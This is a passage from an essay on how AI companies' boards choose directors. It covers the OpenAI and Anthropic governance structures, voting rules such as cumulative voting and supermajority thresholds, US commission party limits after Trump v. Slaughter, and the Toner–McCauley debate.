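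Knyazeva and colleagues studied American companies from 2001 to 2006 and found that those whose directors' professional experience was spread more widely across industries tended to have a lower market value relative to their book value. A one-standard-deviation increase in this spread went with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the ratio. They attributed this to the difficulty of coordinating people with different backgrounds. They tried to separate cause from correlation by using outside constraints on recruitment, such as a shortage of qualified directors nearby, and the result was similar.

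Adding more women or physicists to a board may be a good idea, but it does not guarantee a new opinion about AI. Political donations are not a much better guide to beliefs about AI, because both American parties are divided on it. The political studies do have one advantage here, because directors of listed companies mostly accept that the company should make money. Those who differ in politics therefore usually share a purpose but see the world differently. The studies provide some evidence about that kind of variety, but almost none about directors who reject the company's purpose.

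### A disagreement about delay

Defenders and critics of a shared outlook often have different kinds of agreement in mind. Defenders mostly want directors to agree on the purpose, while critics mostly worry that directors will agree on the facts and on the best means. Directors can share a purpose and still disagree about the facts and about how to achieve that purpose.

Take an invented AI company with seven directors, all of whom want to spread the benefits of AI without causing a disaster. A new model is ready. The safety team asks for three more months, which it expects would halve the chance of a serious incident. All seven directors agree that an incident would do 100 units of harm and that the delay would cost 2 units, mostly because people would have to wait for a useful product. If *p* is the chance of an incident on immediate release, the delay is worthwhile when

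0.5 × *p* × 100 > 2

that is, when *p* is above 4%.

The directors disagree only about *p*. Before they vote, one suggests a quick extra test. An alarming result is five times as likely if the model would cause an incident as if it would not, and a reassuring result is one fifth as likely. The table shows how each director should revise their estimate under the rules of probability.

| Director | First estimate | After an alarming result | After a reassuring result |
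|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| B | 1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| C | 2% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| D | 3% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| E | 6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| F | 10% | 35.7% | 2.2% |
| G | 20% | 55.6% | 4.8% |

Without the test, the board votes 4 to 3 to release the model. After an alarming result, all seven members vote to delay, and after a reassuring one, all but G vote to release. Their views start far apart, but they nearly all agree after one piece of evidence because they want the same thing.

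Now suppose that D cares only about the company's profits. An incident would cost the company 20 units, since most of the harm would fall on other people. D still puts the risk at 3%, but will support the delay only if *p* is above 20%. The alarming result raises D's estimate to 13.4%, as it would for an honest colleague who started at 3%, but D still votes for release. A board with four directors like this would release the model.

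A board can also agree too much about the facts. If all seven directors had started with an estimate of 0.5%, an alarming result would have raised it to only about 2.5%, still too low to justify a delay, so they would have had no reason to order the test. If they had all started at 30%, a reassuring result would have left them at about 8%, and they would have delayed whatever the test showed. The first board might release a dangerous model, the second might hold back a safe one, and neither would have asked for the evidence that could have exposed its mistake.

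Real missions are less precise than this, and the broader a mission is, the more room it leaves for directors who share it to weigh its parts differently. One director might think the delay would do 8 units of harm instead of 2, because the model could help doctors save lives in those three months. That director would want *p* above 16% before agreeing to wait. No safety test will settle how much a life saved this year should count against a small chance of catastrophe.

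Directors can also disguise a disagreement about purpose as one about risk. A director who wants the revenue can simply claim that the risk is 1%. Colleagues can make this harder by asking, before the test, which result would change each director's vote. Someone who honestly thinks the risk is low should be able to name one. If a director can't, the others will have to judge whether that director has a different purpose or good reasons to distrust the test.

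## Selection rules meant to keep several viewpoints on a board

A self-selecting board can lose useful disagreement about the facts just by electing people the majority finds sensible. On the nine-member board in the earlier example, six cautious directors filled every vacancy with another cautious director until the three who worried more about careless rivals had all left.

Boards can adopt rules to slow or stop this process. Some rules affect which candidates directors consider or what they look for. Others change who chooses, how many votes a candidate needs, or how directors may cast their votes.

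### Nominating committees and open calls

A nominating committee is a small group of directors that looks for candidates and recommends some of them to the full board. If nobody on it works for the company, the chief executive has no formal part in the search for his own supervisors. The committee can also change where candidates come from by holding an open call, which means advertising the seat and considering anyone who applies. In the nine nonprofit searches described earlier, open calls drew about 67 applications each.

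The weakness is that a committee can be independent of the company but not of the board's majority. If the nine directors elect a committee of three by simple majority, the six directors in the majority can take all three places. Even if the board drew the names at random, the three dissenters would get two or more places only 23% of the time, and none 24% of the time. The full board also votes on the committee's recommendations, so the six can reject every unfamiliar candidate. Management may keep some influence too. For example, Anthropic's trustees must consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

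A board that holds an open call could also let each committee member put one name on the shortlist, and could publish how many people applied and how many of them the directors already knew. An open call takes little effort and is worth holding even without these additions. It helps a board find good outsiders when it doesn't know any, but does little if the board doesn't want them.

### A matrix of viewpoints

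Many boards keep a skills matrix, a table showing which directors have which useful skills, such as accounting or computer security. When a seat opens, the board looks for someone with skills the current directors lack. A matrix of viewpoints would also include beliefs. An AI company might record whether each director expects powerful models to escape human control, how much harm they think delaying a release does, and how far they trust government regulators.

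A rule meant to keep several viewpoints on the board changes the criteria for choosing among candidates. It could help the six cautious directors notice that they all make the same assumption. The three dissenters could also cite it when they ask for a colleague who shares their concern.

However, a written list does not oblige anyone to fill the gaps. AI safety is on the list for Anthropic's trust, but none of its trustees in October 2026 was a safety researcher. Beliefs are harder to check than expertise, because a candidate can show that she has run a laboratory but can only say that she worries about rivals. The six also fill in the matrix, and might count a colleague with a few mild doubts as already representing the other side.

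### Seats that outsiders fill

A named outside group, such as employees or a public body, rather than the sitting directors, chooses who fills a constituency seat. If outside groups fill three of a board's nine seats, the directors in the other six cannot reduce that number, however long they serve.

They can still outvote the three on everything else, and the outside groups have interests of their own. For example, a director elected by OpenAI's employees might well have opposed Altman's dismissal regardless of the evidence. If a founder decides which groups get a seat, he can also pick groups that already agree with him.

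The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has long combined constituency seats with seats that its board fills. The Signpost (2015), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, described the ten-member board that the foundation had used since 2008:

| Seats | Who chose the trustee |
|---|---|
| 3 | The volunteer community |
| 2 | Chapters, which are mostly national associations of volunteers |
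| 4 | The trustees themselves, for expertise |
| 1 | Reserved for the founder |

The community and the chapters together chose five of the ten trustees, enough to block a motion but one short of passing it. But when one of the four expert seats fell vacant, those five were a majority of the nine remaining trustees and could choose the new expert if they agreed.

But the arrangement did not fully protect the people in those seats. In December 2015 the board removed James Heilman, whom the community had elected earlier that year. The community elected him again in 2017. To make constituency seats effective, a board should let only the constituency remove its director, and should make the definition of the constituency hard to change. In January 2014, for example, Wikimedia extended the chapters' voting rights to organisations based on a theme instead of a country. That change may have been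 fair, but a hostile majority could use the same power to add voters who agree with it.

Wikimedia also has an obvious group to consult, the volunteers who write its encyclopedia. AI companies lack this advantage because nobody can hold an election among all the people AI might affect.

An AI company could instead ask an outside body to appoint directors who do not represent that body. A national academy of sciences might choose an expert on AI safety, or a court might choose a retired judge. Such a body would be less likely to know the founders socially, but it might choose carelessly or have political aims, and a group seeking control of the board would try to influence it. California's memorandum with OpenAI requires less, since it lets the nonprofit's own board choose the nonprofit-only directors.

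### Higher consent thresholds

A board can also require more than a simple majority to elect a director, which gives some dissenters a veto if the threshold is high enough.

Suppose a board of nine is split into factions of six and three, and all nine directors vote on who gets a seat when its term ends. A two-thirds rule requires six votes, so the six can still appoint whomever they like. A three-quarters rule requires seven votes (three quarters of nine is 6.75), so the six need at least one vote from the other three.

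When a director has already left, the result can depend on whether the rule counts only the directors still in office or all nine seats, including the empty one. The table shows the effect on a three-quarters rule.

| Who has left | Split | Three quarters of sitting directors | Three quarters of all nine seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 to 3 | 7 votes: the three can block | 7 votes: the three can block |
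| One of the three | 6 to 2 | 6 votes: the six appoint alone | 7 votes: the two can block |
| One of the six | 5 to 3 | 6 votes: the three can block | 7 votes: the three can block |

If the rule counts only sitting directors, the dissenters lose their veto as soon as one of them leaves, which is when they need it most. Counting all nine seats preserves the veto. A two-thirds rule requires six votes in every row under either method, so it helps the dissenters only after one of the six leaves.

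A veto does not let the three elect anyone. If neither side gives way, the seat stays empty, as seats did at OpenAI in 2023. The design of the Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, creates a similar problem. The commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and it cannot enforce the law without votes from both sides. Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter* notes that the commission has routinely deadlocked in major cases, which frustrates reformers but suits both parties.

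A deadline can prevent a permanent vacancy, but each side's bargaining position depends on who fills the seat once the deadline passes. If a simple majority can fill it after 90 days, the six only have to wait. If an outside body fills it, both sides have a reason to compromise, because neither knows whom that body will choose.

The veto also protects any three directors, whatever their motives. Three friends of the chief executive could use it to stop the other six directors from appointing someone who would supervise him properly.

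### Cumulative voting

Under cumulative voting, each voter gets as many votes as there are seats to fill and may give them all to one candidate. Some companies use it to help minority shareholders elect a director. A board that chooses its own members could have its directors vote this way.

Suppose *n* directors are filling *S* seats, and *m* of them are dissenters. The dissenters can give a single candidate all of their *m* × *S* votes. The others have (*n* − *m*) × *S* votes, but to win every seat they have to spread these over *S* candidates, which leaves at most *n* − *m* for each. The dissenters are therefore sure of a seat if

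*m* × *S* > *n* − *m*

which is the same as

*m* / *n* > 1 / (*S* + 1)

For the three dissenters on the board of nine, the result depends on how many seats the board fills at once.

| Seats filled together | Votes the three can give one candidate | Votes the six can give each of their candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | The six win the seat |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | A tie for the last seat |
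| 3 | 9 | 6 | The three win one seat |

When a board fills one vacancy at a time, cumulative voting is the same as majority voting. To benefit from it, a board has to give its directors fixed terms that end several at a time. If three of nine directors' terms end each year, and each group of three includes one dissenter, the dissenters win one seat every year and the board stays split 6 to 3.

This balance is fragile, because three is the smallest number of dissenters that can win one of three seats. Suppose that two dissenters' terms end in the same year. The three dissenters can win back only one seat, which leaves two of them on the board. The next year those two can give a candidate only six votes, while the other seven directors can give seven to each of their three candidates. The dissenters lose that election and every later one, unless somebody changes sides. A majority could exploit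 this by arranging the terms to suit itself, or by having its own members resign early so that the board fills their seats one by one.

The dissenters also have to agree on a candidate. If each of the three gives all their three votes to a different person, none of those people beats a candidate with six votes.

### Selection by lot

A board could draw a new director at random from a list of suitable people. This takes the final choice away from the majority, and a director chosen this way owes nobody a favour. But if the majority writes the list, the draw will produce somebody the majority likes. The people who write the list also have to set a high enough standard, since the draw could pick anyone on it.

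A better version would let every director nominate one person. Suppose each of the nine directors is equally likely to leave, each of the remaining eight nominates someone who shares their view, and the board draws one of the eight names at random. The expected number of dissenters then stays at three, however many directors leave.

The actual number still drifts up and down by chance, and a side that loses all its seats has nobody left to nominate a replacement. Even a perfectly fair rule will therefore eventually leave one side holding every seat on a small board. The six have a two in three chance of being that side. Reaching that point takes about 42 departures on average, or around 60 years at the pace of turnover used earlier, which is much slower than under majority voting.

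Filling every seat by lot from a large outside pool avoids this drift, but the results vary by chance. If a third of the pool shares the dissenters' view, people with that view have about a 14% chance of getting at least five of the nine seats and a 3% chance of getting none.

### Party limits on federal commissions

The best evidence on rules meant to keep several viewpoints on a board comes from the US government. More than half of the federal agencies run by a board or commission have a limit on how many members can belong to one political party, usually a bare majority. Congress has used such limits since at least 1882, when it allowed no more than three of the five members of a commission for Utah to come from one party. These bodies do not choose their own members, because the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but the president is similarly tempted to appoint people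 who agree with him.

Sceptics long suspected that presidents evaded the limits by appointing members of the other party who shared their views. James Quello, for example, took a Democratic seat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under Richard Nixon after giving $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested this suspicion with data on 578 people whom six presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. They estimated each person's politics from their campaign donations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), and compared appointees from the president's party with those from outside it.

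| President | Average for own party | Average for others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | −0.494 | 0.301 | 0.795 |
| Reagan | 0.797 | −0.005 | 0.802 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.846 | −0.162 | 1.008 |
| Clinton | −0.875 | 0.747 | 1.622 |
| George W. Bush | 0.873 | −0.830 | 1.703 |
| Obama | −1.015 | 0.902 | 1.917 |

The gap more than doubled. The Carter figure is imprecise because it rests on only 20 appointees, but the trend across the other presidents is clear. Reagan's appointees from outside his party were centrists on average. From 2000 to 2014, Democratic appointees had almost the same politics whether a Republican or a Democratic president chose them, and so did Republican appointees.

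Feinstein and Hemel found that the evidence fitted a change in the parties better than pressure from senators. Liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became rare, so a president who needed a qualified person from the other party could no longer easily find one who agreed with him. If senators had forced presidents to choose genuine opponents, the gap should have been wider when the other party controlled the Senate, but Feinstein and Hemel found no such pattern.

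The study relies on data about political donations, as the research on directors' politics does. Feinstein and Hemel measured who sat on the agencies, not how well the agencies worked, and they warned against concluding that the limits are desirable.

This kind of rule had little effect until party membership became a good guide to a person's politics, after which it had a strong effect. AI has no label that is as informative as party membership became, so reserving a board seat for a "safety expert" today might have about as little effect as reserving one for a Democrat did in 1975.

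### The limits after *Trump v. Slaughter*

These party limits became much less effective after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. He removed Democrats from several agencies, which The Washington Times (2025) described as a break with more than a century of tradition. One of those Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, sued.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her removal in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the president must be able to dismiss officials who exercise executive power, and that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". The case was about removal, so the Court did not decide whether Congress may still limit how many commissioners come from one party.

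Some lawyers think those limits are invalid as well. Before the ruling, Sharfman and Morgan argued in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* that if Congress cannot restrict whom the president dismisses, it cannot restrict whom he appoints. They also thought few people could sue. A company under investigation would have to show that a commission with five Republicans had treated it differently from one with three Republicans and two Democrats, which they considered almost impossible.

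The FCC may provide the test. By September 2026 it had two Republicans, one Democrat and two empty seats, and it needs three members to act. Trump had nominated a third Republican, Danielle Thumann Severs. If the Senate confirms her, he could dismiss the Democrat, Anna Gomez, and the commission could still act.

Whether this would be legal depends on the same ambiguity that affects the three-quarters rule. The law limits each party to the smallest number of commissioners that makes "a majority of the full membership of the Commission". If "full membership" means all five seats, one party may hold three, and a commission of three Republicans is legal. If it means the commissioners in office, one party may hold only two of the three filled seats. *Wyden Warns an All-Republican FCC Could Violate Federal Law* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026) defends the second reading on the grounds that Congress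 replaced a fixed number with this formula in 1982. Levin (2026), in *The "Particular Dangers" of Slaughter's Impact on the FCC*, also thinks Congress wanted both parties represented, but admits the wording is awkward and a court might disagree.

Democratic senators have tried to protect the FCC's party balance by asking for nominees in pairs, one from each party. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) lists such requests from April 2025 onwards. The requests had little effect. Democrats boycotted the committee's vote on Severs, an FCC nominee, but the committee still sent her nomination to the full Senate on 18 November 2026 (Mollenkamp, *FCC pick advanced by Senate Commerce after Democratic boycott*, 2026).

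The constitutional arguments do not apply to a private company, but two of the practical problems do. A rule that gives dissenters a seat does little if the majority can remove them, as Heilman's case also showed. A rule also needs somebody who can enforce it. At a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, that is mainly the state attorney general. At Anthropic, the company itself and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce the trust agreement. None of these has an obvious interest in preserving a variety of opinions on the board.

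Levin also writes that when a minority commissioner dissents, companies can use the dissent's arguments to challenge the decision in court, which gives the majority a reason to fix the problems first. An outvoted director at an AI company usually has no outside audience for an objection. A board could provide one by letting any director send a written objection to the attorney general or, on safety questions, publish it.

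### What counts as a different viewpoint

A board that reserves seats for particular viewpoints needs a way to tell who holds those views. Suppose it reserves a seat for someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade is above 10%. A majority that considers the danger remote can follow the rule by choosing a candidate who says 11% over one who says 40%, and so gain a colleague who will rarely disagree with it.

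Members can also change their party affiliation. The US Commission on Civil Rights has eight members, and no more than four may belong to one party. According to Feinstein and Hemel, two Republican members re-registered as independents in 2003 and 2004, which let President George W. Bush appoint two more Republicans. Six of the eight members were then Republicans or had recently been. The Justice Department approved the appointments because it considered only which party the other members belonged to when the new ones joined.

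A stricter rule would have to examine what people believe, and candidates would learn which answers win the seat. If the director in the 10% seat sees reassuring evidence and lowers her estimate to 5%, the board has to decide whether she may stay. Removing her would punish her for learning, but keeping her would mean the seat no longer represents the view it was created for. Most directors would also resent having to speak for one opinion on every subject, and their colleagues might stop listening to someone whose vote they could predict.

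Cumulative voting and higher thresholds avoid these difficulties because they do not define any viewpoint. Dissenters decide what they disagree about and whom they trust. But these rules protect any minority that is large enough, including directors who reject the company's mission and want to sell the company.

Instead of sorting candidates into camps, a board could ask them to publish specific predictions, as Christiano did when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board could then see how widely its members' expectations differed and later check whose predictions were accurate. Candidates could still lie, but they would risk embarrassment if their published predictions turned out to be wrong.

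### Toner and McCauley's argument for regulation

Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, came to think that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them. They made this argument in *The Economist* in May 2024, Business Insider reported, and stood by their decision to dismiss him. They thought that his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance, and that a company's own rules could not reliably withstand the pressure to make money.

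The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 supports doubts about how much selection rules can do, because choosing directors differently would probably not have stopped it. But this was only one case, and a better prepared board might have held out against the staff.

According to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies*, Toner also proposed outside auditors and incident-reporting systems, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework". An auditor would help even a like-minded board by giving its directors information that management had not selected.

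IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, an essay about the OpenAI crisis, argued that accountability was too important to leave to appointed directors. It also dismissed state regulation as sluggish, and preferred a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity.

Taylor and Summers replied for OpenAI's new board in *The Economist* four days after the original article. They rejected the two former directors' claims and described Altman as "highly forthcoming" (Business Insider, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors*, 2024). They also cited the WilmerHale inquiry, which they said had found no safety concerns that justified removing him (Benzinga, *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'*). They partly agreed with their critics on regulation. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala,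 2024) reported that the board accepted the need for effective regulation and had discussed AI with government officials.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accepted some of this, including the talks with governments. But in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he doubted that Taylor and Summers had written in good faith.

Their reply defends Altman better than it defends self-governance. They had worked with him for six months and could fairly report that he had been open with them. However, WilmerHale's findings do not show whether a board can resist commercial pressure. Toner and McCauley's argument would apply even to a company with a perfectly honest chief executive, because staff and investors could still threaten to leave over a board decision that cost them too much money.
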